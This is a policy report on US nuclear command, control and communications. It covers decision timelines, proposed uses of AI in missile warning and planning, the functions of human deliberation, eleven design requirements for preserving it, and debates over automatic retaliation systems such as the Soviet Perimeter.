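# Human deliberation as a design requirement in decisions to use nuclear weapons

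## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each needs a system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Every nuclear-armed state that has spoken on the matter says that people will make the decision. There is less agreement on what those people need to decide well. Deliberation means weighing evidence, purposes and alternatives before a decision, with a real possibility of refusing or waiting. It takes time, and a system designed to launch missiles before incoming ones can destroy them leaves little time for it. The United States is now rebuilding its NC3 and considering where artificial intelligence (AI) belongs in it, which raises the question of whether the system must provide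 for human deliberation or whether deliberation is a delay that better machines should shorten.

The American system has the fullest public record, but Washington classifies much of the detail, so the public account comes from official statements, testimony and the work of outside specialists. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the American system as a system of systems, with more than 200 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space by some estimates. India and Pakistan give the decision to collective bodies under their prime ministers, and China runs a simpler network with less Cold War hardware to replace.

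### From the sensors to the launch crews

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the US system through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground-based radars track the missiles. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds and raises an alert. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US rule requires two different and independent sensor systems to detect the threat before an alert is raised. Officers in the warning and command centres then judge whether the alert is real.

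The president may hear of a threat before the two-sensor rule is satisfied. Hays allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Blair, a Princeton researcher who co-founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, writes in the 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces, tries to get a head start by activating the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack. He says it sometimes does so before any missile has been launched.

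If the threat looks serious, a series of conference calls begins. Participants in the early calls assess the warning data. A missile attack conference then brings in the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command centre. In a last round of calls, participants oversee the sending of orders. Hays notes that each call follows a structured script. According to Blair, in exercises and real incidents over the decade before he wrote, key advisers were often not notified in time, and sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone on the line with the head of STRATCOM.

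The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options and their consequences. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a one-page graphic of the main options. STRATCOM prepared nearly all of these options in advance. The president can ask for a new one, but Blair estimates that it would take hours or days to develop, while a prepared option takes minutes. The president may consult everyone on the call or no one, and needs no one's consent, a rule known as sole authority. Advisers can try to change the president's mind only until the Pentagon sends the formal order.

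To give the order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit", which proves the president's identity to the Pentagon command centre. The centre has been listening to the discussion and has already begun drafting the launch message. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan to use, the starting time and the codes that the crews need. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers compare these codes with their own, and if they match, the crews treat the order as the president's and carry it out. Missiles in silos launch within minutes. Submarines can fire about 15 minutes after the order, while bombers must fly for about eight hours before releasing their weapons. STRATCOM could try to cancel the order, but Blair thinks the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late to stop the launch, so any deliberation has to happen before the order goes out.

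### First use, response to a warning, retaliation after impact

The same procedure serves three quite different situations.

First use means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has done so. In this case the president starts the process and can call the conference at any time. Blair expects that in most crises a president would consult closely, and that planning, briefings and rising alert levels might take a long time. Because no missiles are incoming, there is usually time to deliberate, unless the president believes that an attack is about to begin. But the procedure does not require anyone to use that time, and a president in a hurry can move from the call to the order about as fast as if warheads were on the way.

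A response to a warning starts with the sensors and moves up to the president. Officers at each level work through checklists and expect the level above to authorise retaliation. Blair calls the result "a rote enactment of a prepared script". The military uses the word "jamming" for pressing the president to authorise a strike quickly during a real or apparent attack. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that policy was based on the assumption that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. He said the operational plans were never based on this and pushed the president towards launch under attack, by which he meant firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning, but according to Blair, exercises continued to feature the same pressure. The president has the least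 time to decide in this situation, and the evidence is also the most doubtful because the warning may be a false alarm.

The procedure is designed to be fast because a president who waits may lose part of the nuclear force and some of the means of directing the rest. The silo missiles are in fixed locations, the bombers in peacetime are on the ground without nuclear weapons aboard, and the command network is vulnerable. Blair, a severe critic of the procedure, still considers its ability to respond quickly a virtue as long as those weaknesses last.

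Retaliating only after impact removes the largest doubt, whether the attack is real, because nuclear explosions have occurred and sensors aboard GPS satellites can detect and characterise them. A state can wait this long if it has a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines come closest to providing this. Blair says that they can wait months for orders from higher authority, and that a decision to retaliate could in theory take days or weeks. But there may be no legitimate leader still alive with working links to advisers and forces, and no one may be able to make out what has happened. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, describes a "fuzzy picture" in which staff struggle to keep track of which targets still exist while the president has to keep making decisions.

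The US government does not say which of these moments its plans favour for responding to an attack. Hays writes that the plans contain elements of firing on warning, firing after the first detonations and riding out the whole strike, and that the ambiguity is deliberate. He calls firing before impact "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. This report follows Butler, who uses the labels differently.

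### How many minutes the president has

Blair's published estimates give a rough timeline for a decision made on warning of an attack. A missile launched from the other side of the planet reaches US territory in about 30 minutes, and one from a forward-deployed submarine in about 15. Warning crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to say whether North America is under nuclear attack. The briefing that follows may last as little as 30 seconds. After the president has chosen, authentication takes a few seconds, preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and a silo crew's checklist takes a little over one. Blair estimates that as many as 400 silo missiles could depart in under five minutes from the president's order.

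| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Assessment by warning crews | −3 min | −3 min |
| Briefing, at its shortest | −0.5 min | −0.5 min |
| Order, transmission and silo launch | −5 min | −5 min |
| Left for everything else | 21.5 min | 6.5 min |

The last row, "Everything else", includes time to think, but also the delay between a missile's ignition and the first sensor report, and the time it takes to reach the president and connect the call. Blair gives no figure for either delay. A launch that takes less than the full five minutes would leave slightly more time. For the submarine case, the result is close to Blair's own statement that a president may have to "deliberate and decide" in six minutes or less.

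The president could have less time than the land-based column shows, because an attacker with both kinds of missile could aim the faster ones at the command posts and communications through which the president acts. The president would then have only the shorter time in which to decide. Some attacks would allow even less. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental missiles but only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic ones. On these figures, any warning shorter than eight and a half minutes leaves the president no time to decide if the silo missiles are to escape the attack.

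These estimates come from one specialist, who was arguing for change in 2018, but few dispute their order of magnitude. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also gives the president tens of minutes at best and perhaps substantially less.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation use three phrases to describe human control over a system. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without authorisation and nobody can intervene. Hesitation therefore prevents the action when a person is in the loop but lets it go ahead when the person is on the loop. Officials do not always distinguish between these two arrangements. TWZ's article on a 2025 Air Force symposium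 reports that officers there stressed that humans would always be, in the article's words, "in or at least on the loop", although one of them, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, said explicitly that the president would always decide on use.

Having a human in the loop does not ensure deliberation. A Minuteman crew in its underground launch centre is in the loop in the strictest sense, since the missiles stay in their silos until it acts. Its task is to check that the codes match and complete the checklist, not to judge whether the warning was sound or the order wise. The crew's role is limited by design, but a president with a 30-second briefing, a page of options and a room full of people waiting for the expected answer can end up in much the same position. The system would still correctly count as having a human in the loop.

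### What machines do now, and what officials want from AI

Automation in this field dates back to the 1950s, when the United States began an air-defence network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software converts raw sensor feeds into a threat assessment, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units, lays out options and their consequences for commanders, and composes the emergency message once a person has decided. None of this software makes the launch decision. Much of the work around it is still manual. *ChatNC3*, a Breaking Defense report of a public debate between two specialists in early 2025, describes operations centres where staff officers type in information or read it out over secure phones, and notes that NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019.

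Officials have been fairly open about how they would like to use AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. In a talk a few months earlier, quoted by TWZ, he gave the example of planning. If a president asks for something outside the prepared plans, he would like to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. At the 2025 symposium Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of using AI to predict maintenance needs and watch for cybersecurity trends.

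The most specific request concerns missile warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for software to combine satellite, radar, video and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts are meant to serve an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process. The solicitation covers space and missile threats in general, and the article does not mention NC3. But Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, treats both the solicitation and machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks as signs of where nuclear early warning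 might go. She notes that human operators still interpret what the warning systems report.

It is hard to tell from outside how much AI has been integrated into the nuclear system itself. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is under way, based partly on agreements under which US nuclear weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is weak evidence, since testing a model in a laboratory is very different from using it in a warning network. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that in August 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI among his current tasks, without saying how far the two overlap. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, specialists in military AI interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work,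 though some effort on NC3 cybersecurity continues. Their view seems safer for now. The direction of change is clearer than its speed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

Faster assessment would give a president significantly more time, but still not much. If software made the three-minute assessment instantaneous, a president facing a submarine-launched missile would have nine and a half minutes instead of six and a half.

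### A leftover cost or a required function

These plans reflect a disagreement about what the human role is for. One view treats human slowness as a leftover inefficiency. Machines detect, sort and transmit in seconds while people take minutes, so people should do only what machines cannot yet do reliably. Hardly any official would say this so bluntly, but Neuman came close when he said that the human in the loop should really just be there to inform and to make sure that the transmitted data is right. He was talking largely about communications, and he insisted on keeping that human because corrupted data could mislead an AI system without anyone knowing. But a person whose job is to verify a message has no authority to question whether anyone should send it.

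The opposing view is that the system must give people time to question, consult and refuse, just as it must give them working radios. Blair calls a six-minute deadline "ridiculous" and would change the forces and procedures so that the president no longer faces one. People who favor AI do not necessarily hold the first view. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for AI in a debate covered by Breaking Defense, calls the matter "an optimization question", but she wants to speed up the analysis to give the human decision-maker more room. Hays likewise hopes that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences among more people. Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, doubted that anyone could train such a system, since there is no data from nuclear wars.

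In practice, the two views differ on who gets the minutes that a faster machine saves. Unless someone reserves those minutes for the president and the advisers, the military can use them to launch earlier instead. The Innovation Unit's solicitation limits the machine's delay to five seconds. A designer who holds the second view would also need to set a minimum time for human deliberation, and then find the sensors, forces and procedures that could preserve it.

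## Stating what deliberation must accomplish

An engineer who has to reserve time for human deliberation needs to know what people must do in that time. Most statements on the subject don't specify this. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that launch decisions should remain the sole domain of human leaders, but even a president rushed through a prepared script would satisfy that rule. A specification has to define the tasks involved in deliberation so that an inspector can tell whether people can perform them in the system.

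US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, sets a precedent for treating judgement as a matter of design. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Institute for National Strategic Studies argues more generally that constraints work better when designers build them into interfaces, escalation thresholds and command workflows than when reviewers add them from outside.

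The literature on nuclear strategy, law and ethics gives deliberation five functions. People must question the evidence and judge whether using the weapons would serve any purpose that justifies the harm. Their decision should leave someone answerable in law and morals, carry legitimate political authority, and keep open the chance to communicate, bargain and stop. Some reasons for requiring people to do these things are contingent, because they depend on machines making mistakes, and a requirement that rests only on such reasons will lapse when machines become good enough. Other reasons are permanent, because they would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake.

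### Questioning the evidence

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Its radar signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The station corrected the report before NORAD, the North American air defence command, informed the president. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, uses the case in "Salvific User Error", an article in the journal Survival. The bookseller Hugendubel's summary of the issue, *Survival 68.2 (April-May 2026)* (2026), describes his subject as the role of human judgement in averting nuclear use, and RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, reports his argument at length.

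The 99.9 per cent figure depended on the computer's model of what could cause a strong radar echo, and its designers had not allowed for the Moon. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a senior NORAD officer asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack on North America very unlikely. The officer used knowledge that the warning system did not contain, and Orlando interprets the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a computer's report of five missiles in 1983, in much the same way.

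Human operators can also miss a machine's error. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators in the loop. It adds that neural networks are hard to explain, which gives an operator less to question. NTI (2025), a nuclear security non-profit, raises the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information people use to decide.

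A better machine could take over much of this function. Orlando argues that a slight departure from standard procedure can paralyse or fool an AI system, citing CAPTCHA puzzles and GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and arguments from its failings weaken with each new generation of models. A later system could well check both the Moon's position and the Soviet leader's whereabouts.

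Proving that the machine was good enough would be much harder. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system has completed n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing in service that a machine would wrongly confirm an attack less than once in 10,000 years would therefore take about 30,000 years without an error. Simulations could provide trials faster, but they would test only the faults that their designers had thought of. A good enough machine would remove the reason for human questioning, but nobody is likely to be able to show soon that a machine is good enough.

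### Judging whether use would serve a purpose

Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the military had so far been to win wars and must now be to avert them (quoted in a Modern War Institute article on AI and deterrence). His view makes it unclear what a leader should do once deterrence has failed, because retaliation cannot avert an attack that has already happened. It might prevent further salvos or shorten the war, but it might also provoke a larger attack, and which is likelier depends on facts that nobody has before the day of the attack.

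International law requires a similar judgement. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use would have to meet the conditions for self-defence, which include necessity and proportionality, and comply with humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians and unnecessary suffering. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, they found that use would generally violate humanitarian law, but said they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The opinion does not bind states, but a leader who relies on the possible exception has to establish that survival is at stake and that a strike on the chosen targets is necessary and proportionate, which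 no one can do years ahead.

A little decision theory separates this function from the checking of evidence. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, F the harm done by launching when there is no attack, and W the extra harm that comes from waiting when there is one. A leader who wants to minimise expected harm should launch only if pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + W).

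If F is 10,000 times as large as W, the threshold is about 99.99 per cent, and the Greenland reading would have fallen short of it even if taken at face value. Sensors can supply an estimate of p but not of F and W, which express how bad it would be to kill millions of people by mistake compared with losing part of an arsenal. A secure second strike makes W small because the state can still retaliate later. If retaliation would serve no purpose, W is zero and no degree of certainty justifies launching.

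Machines could help a great deal with the forecasts behind those numbers. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. People are also bad at weighing deaths on this scale. The psychologist Paul Slovic is known for research on "psychic numbing", the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present AI systems could amplify such blind spots. A later system, though, might weigh a million deaths more steadily than a frightened president does.

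If a machine could judge perfectly, the argument that people judge better would no longer hold. Someone would still have to decide what the state is fighting for and what losses it will accept. The case for leaving that decision to people would then rest on political authority, because skill in calculation does not entitle anyone to make it for a whole country.

### Leaving someone answerable

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a weapon that chooses its own targets in ways its makers cannot predict, and that deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the system might behave unexpectedly,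 or to blame the commander, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

Sparrow was writing about battlefield weapons. Most decisions on nuclear use are closer to the earlier decision to go to war, and *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles about AI in that decision. At this level the responsibility gap is never complete, because a state answers under international law for what its forces do, even if software chose when to strike. But state responsibility mainly produces claims between governments and does not identify a person who has to explain why the strike was right.

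After a nuclear war, there may be no one to hear that explanation. But answerability has most of its practical effect beforehand, because a person who knows the decision will be theirs has a strong reason to ask for better evidence or to refuse.

A more accurate machine would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but it could not be held responsible for those it did cause. Sparrow argues that this gap in responsibility widens as weapons become more autonomous. This reason for requiring human deliberation will remain, however accurate machines become, as long as people cannot hold them to account.

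### Acting with legitimate authority

Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the US Constitution places two checks on war. Congress has to debate and declare it, and the population has to consent by agreeing to fight, which soldiers can refuse to do in large numbers if they think a war is wrong. Nuclear weapons let one person kill millions without either form of consent. Scarry concludes that the weapons themselves are incompatible with the Constitution, a conclusion no US government has accepted. A designer needs only the more modest premise that killing on this scale in a people's name requires authority that comes from them, even if the decision is right.

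Sorota makes the same point about machines in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, a Noema essay about public administration. He argues that even a perfectly transparent system would not be enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and people also need a way to contest it. He cites the automated welfare checks in the Netherlands that led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The victims of a nuclear strike could not object afterwards, as those families could, so any consent or objection must come before the order if it is to count.

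The argument from legitimacy also counts against a president who decides alone in six minutes, since that president hardly consults the people either. JURIST's *Rambling Toward Chaos*, a commentary on presidential launch authority, calls such unchecked power unconstitutional on its face and finds no convincing strategic argument for it. Anyone who opposes automation on grounds of legitimacy therefore has to say whose consent a human decision needs. An elected president at least has a mandate that voters gave and can withdraw, which a machine lacks however accurate it is. A legislature could pass a law authorizing a machine to launch, but it would be consenting to a war before anyone knew which war it was.

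### Keeping open the chance to communicate, bargain and stop

The economist Thomas Schelling treated war as a violent form of bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that the damage a state can still do gives it more leverage than the damage it has already done. To use that leverage, the state has to hold weapons back, and someone who can accept terms has to survive on the other side. He thought the greatest mischief anyone could build into military forces was a premium on haste, meaning an advantage in striking first if war comes.

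Orlando's main claim, which draws on Schelling and Brodie, is that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess. He thinks purely rational deterrence would lead to disaster, and that doubt, fear and caution sustain deterrence even though they look like human defects, hence the "user error" in his title. According to a War on the Rocks article on Schelling and AI, speed, shorter decision times and less human agency increase the role of chance in a crisis. Schelling saw some bargaining value in threats that leave something to chance, and some people defend automation for that reason.

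Orlando partly concedes the point. He expects that rival states may eventually automate launch decisions, and suggests that attackers who fear a response without conscience or hesitation will be less likely to attack. He calls this a modified "madman theory". Yet he also concludes that automation would bring nuclear states no gain in security and would expose the world to catastrophe. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if fear of an automatic response deters attacks, automation brings some gain in security, and he needs to show that the risk of accidents outweighs it.

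A machine could carry messages, translate them and draft terms faster than diplomats, and two negotiating programs might agree on a ceasefire in seconds, so the slowness of human negotiation does not justify keeping people in charge of it. But the value of an offer to stop depends on the power to make one's own forces stop, and a government has to back the offer. A fixed plan also cannot take account of an offer that arrives after the plan's conditions are met. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

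### Which reasons would lapse

| Function | What a better machine could take over | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the evidence | Most checking, once someone could prove its reliability | Deciding how certain is certain enough |
| Judging the purpose | Forecasts of deaths, damage and escalation | Choosing the aims and the price |
| Leaving someone answerable | Keeping the record | Giving the reasons and taking the blame |
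| Acting with authority | Informing those who decide | The decision |
| Communicating and stopping | Transmission, translation, draft terms | Making a commitment and keeping it |

Much of the public case for human control rests on the middle column. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists miscalculation by machines and AI-induced accidents among the risks, and engineers can hope to reduce both. Peters thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions are likely to outweigh the benefits, but that balance could change. According to the ChinaTalk interview, the 2022 review's sentence about a human in the loop appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation, so the review also presents human involvement as a safeguard against accidents. Lin (2025) wants any use of AI to minimise catastrophic risk and to preserve human judgement.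 Both aims currently support keeping humans in control, but they might conflict if machines improved.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* does separate the two kinds of reason. It accepts that technology may advance and that states may change or ignore their laws, but holds that nuclear use will always depend on decisions about politics and war. That prediction is doubtful, since a government could build an automatic system anyway. But the article is right that the government would then be handing the system a decision about politics and war.

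If a machine made fewer mistaken launches than people, insisting on human authority for permanent reasons could mean accepting a higher risk of accidental nuclear war, which few people would want. A designer can avoid most of that added risk by letting the machine, which is better at recognising false alarms, object to a launch but not order one. People would still decide. This arrangement would do worse than giving the machine full authority only when people wrongly failed to retaliate, and a secure second strike reduces that loss because they can reconsider later.

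### A leader who approved the plan in advance

Leaders could also deliberate in advance, spending weeks in peacetime with lawyers, scientists and allies before approving a plan that runs automatically when certain conditions occur. They would have had a real chance to refuse, and would probably have thought harder than a president woken at night with six minutes to decide. People bind themselves in advance for good reasons in other settings, such as when they sign instructions for their medical care in case they become unable to choose. The options in the president's satchel were also planned in advance.

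The objection is partly right. Lawyers can examine targets, analysts can estimate deaths and leaders can rule out classes of attack better in peacetime than in a crisis. The person who signs the plan is also clearly answerable for signing it. But that person approved a response to a description, such as "a large attack is under way", and on the day someone has to find out whether events fit it. In October 1960 the computer wrongly indicated that they did. The signatory also cannot know in advance whether the attack will begin by accident, or whether the attacking government will then fall or try to call.

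Approval given in advance can also lose its authority. A plan can outlast the term of the leader who approved it, and voters who elected someone else have not agreed to the previous leader's war. The comparison to advance medical instructions fails here too, because patients bind only themselves, and doctors still examine them before following the instructions.

Advance approval can therefore prepare a decision but cannot replace it while anyone can still make one. The case for it is strongest when hundreds of detonations have left no doubt about the attack and may have killed everyone authorized to respond, because the only alternative to a decision made earlier may then be no decision.

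### Responsibility for building it or switching it on

One reply to Sparrow's argument is that the people who built the system or switched it on are responsible. This is correct for a simple trigger. A soldier who lays a mine is responsible for harming the person who steps on it, even though he never chose the victim, because the mine does exactly what he expected. An automatic retaliation system with preset conditions is much more like a mine than like Sparrow's robot, because the leader who activates it knows what will follow.

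Even with a system that learns, the gap is narrower than Sparrow suggests, because a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the moral question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate their design to ensure this. Such regulation could work for a weapon that makes occasional mistakes in thousands of engagements, because regulators can measure how often it fails, but they have no way to measure a failure rate for nuclear launches.

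So the reply resolves most of the problem of blame, but less of the problem of the duty to give reasons. The leader who switched the system on can explain that choice, but no one can explain why it was right to launch on this particular day against this particular enemy, because no one made that judgement. Over several decades, responsibility also spreads among contractors, officers and successive leaders who each left the system running. The responsibility argument still counts against automatic launch, but it is weaker than its popularity suggests, so the case must depend more on the argument from legitimate authority.

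Simply naming someone as responsible for the decision would technically satisfy the responsibility argument. Sorota describes officials in automated offices who seldom override the machine, partly because their institution discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how. Holding such a person responsible for a nuclear strike would be unfair and would not improve the decision.

### The requirements

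A reviewer with access to the system, its war plans and its exercise records could check the requirements below. The list requires each state to specify how many minutes people need and who should decide, but it doesn't prescribe the answers because they depend on the state's forces and constitution.

1. **Fresh decision.** A person or body with legal authority decides on each nuclear use after learning of the events that prompted it. The system fails if any combination of sensor readings, software outputs or lost communications can launch a weapon, or unlock the authority to launch one, without that decision.
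2. **Open evidence.** The decision-maker can find out what each sensor reported, which sensors are independent of one another, and what other than an attack could explain the reports. The system fails if the briefing offers only a verdict or a confidence score.
3. **A duty to doubt.** At least one adviser has the task of arguing that the warning is false, with access to information from outside the warning network. The system fails if exercise records show that nobody did this.
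4. **Reserved time.** The state has set a minimum time, in writing, between the end of the briefing and the earliest possible order. The system fails if there is no such figure, if exercises cut into it, or if planners have used faster software to shorten it.
5. **Waiting as an option.** The choices in front of the decision-maker include waiting and refusing, and neither takes more steps than ordering a strike. The system fails if it treats silence or a broken link as consent.
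6. **A stated purpose.** For each strike, the briefing gives its purpose, the deaths to expect, and a legal judgement of necessity, proportionality and the protection of civilians in the present circumstances. The system fails if the only legal review took place before the crisis.
7. **An answerable decision-maker.** A record shows who decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. The system fails if an investigator could not establish this afterwards, or if the person named had no practical power to refuse.
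8. **Current authority.** Whoever decides holds the necessary office at that moment. The system fails if a plan can run on the approval of someone who has left office.
9. **Contact with the adversary.** The decision-maker can reach the other side before and after the first nuclear use, and the procedure includes a point at which to try. The system fails if either side's opening strike would probably destroy the link.
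10. **Points at which to stop.** Every plan with more than one salvo contains a pause, after which further firing needs a new decision. The system fails if a single order commits the state to the whole sequence.
11. **No waiver for accuracy.** Proof that machines have improved may change how people check the evidence. The system fails if the state has cited such proof as grounds for removing the human decision.

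## Deciding whether automatic retaliation would serve better

The first of these requirements rules out automatic retaliation, in which a system launches weapons, or releases the authority to launch them, once preset conditions are met and without a new decision by national leaders. Defenders of automation make the serious argument that an enemy certain of retaliation will not attack, so nobody will have to deliberate about a nuclear war at all. Requiring deliberation would be a mistake if it made war more likely.

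### Two arguments for automation

One argument for automatic retaliation is that it makes decapitation pointless. In a decapitation strike, an attacker kills the enemy's leaders and cuts their communications in the opening minutes, hoping that nobody will be left to order the launch of the remaining missiles. Automation could also protect deliberation by giving leaders more time. A president who knows that retaliation will follow even if everyone in the capital dies has less need to launch under attack, and can wait to see whether the warning is false.

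The other argument concerns credibility. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is close to suicide, so the other side may not believe the threat. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to avoid a fall.

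Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic launch system would commit a leader to retaliation more firmly than other methods. They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car has the advantage. Leaders can also raise the risk by making public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, but a person can still decide to back down. A computer would launch whatever the consequences, unless its programmers had designed it to take them into account.

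Schelling's climber raises the risk by degrees and can step back at any moment, but an automatic launcher has a fixed trigger. It makes retaliation nearly certain if the enemy crosses a set line, and it adds some risk of a launch when the enemy has done nothing. The enemy can avoid the first danger by staying behind the line. It can do nothing about the second, so that risk gives it no reason to behave better, although it may frighten both sides into ending the crisis.

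Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had already considered an extreme version of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer that would set it off if, for example, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn thought this doomsday machine would have most of the qualities people want in a deterrent, since it would be frightening, persuasive and almost impossible to evade. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. He thought that even a design that made deterrence as certain as possible had to account for what would happen if deterrence failed.

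### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, fits the argument about dead leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Blair described it publicly in 1993. Most of the evidence comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers, whose accounts broadly agree on the sequence. Perimeter stood idle until the leadership switched it on in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that officers in the bunker could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

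Leaders had to activate the system, and officers had to fire the command rockets. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and decided against it.

It is less clear how much those officers could decide. They would have been underground, cut off from their superiors and holding orders that anticipated this situation. They might have refused to launch, or followed their orders like a Minuteman crew working through its checklist. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) emphasise the machinery, citing Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s and has described the system as improved and functioning. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. Outsiders do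 not know whether any modernisation has kept the officers in the system.

Perimeter counts as automatic retaliation because a machine releases the authority to launch when preset conditions are met. But its trigger was much stricter than a missile warning, since it required radiation, seismic shocks and a pressure wave on Soviet soil. The Moon, which a radar station in Greenland mistook for a missile attack in 1960, could not have produced those signs. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, which makes it a poor example of a binding commitment used to deter, since an enemy has to know about a commitment to be deterred by it.

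### A proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, wanted the United States to consider a system of automatic retaliation that went further than the Soviet Union's. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stressed that the system would be more than a dead man's switch because it would base its choice on its own assessment of the threat.

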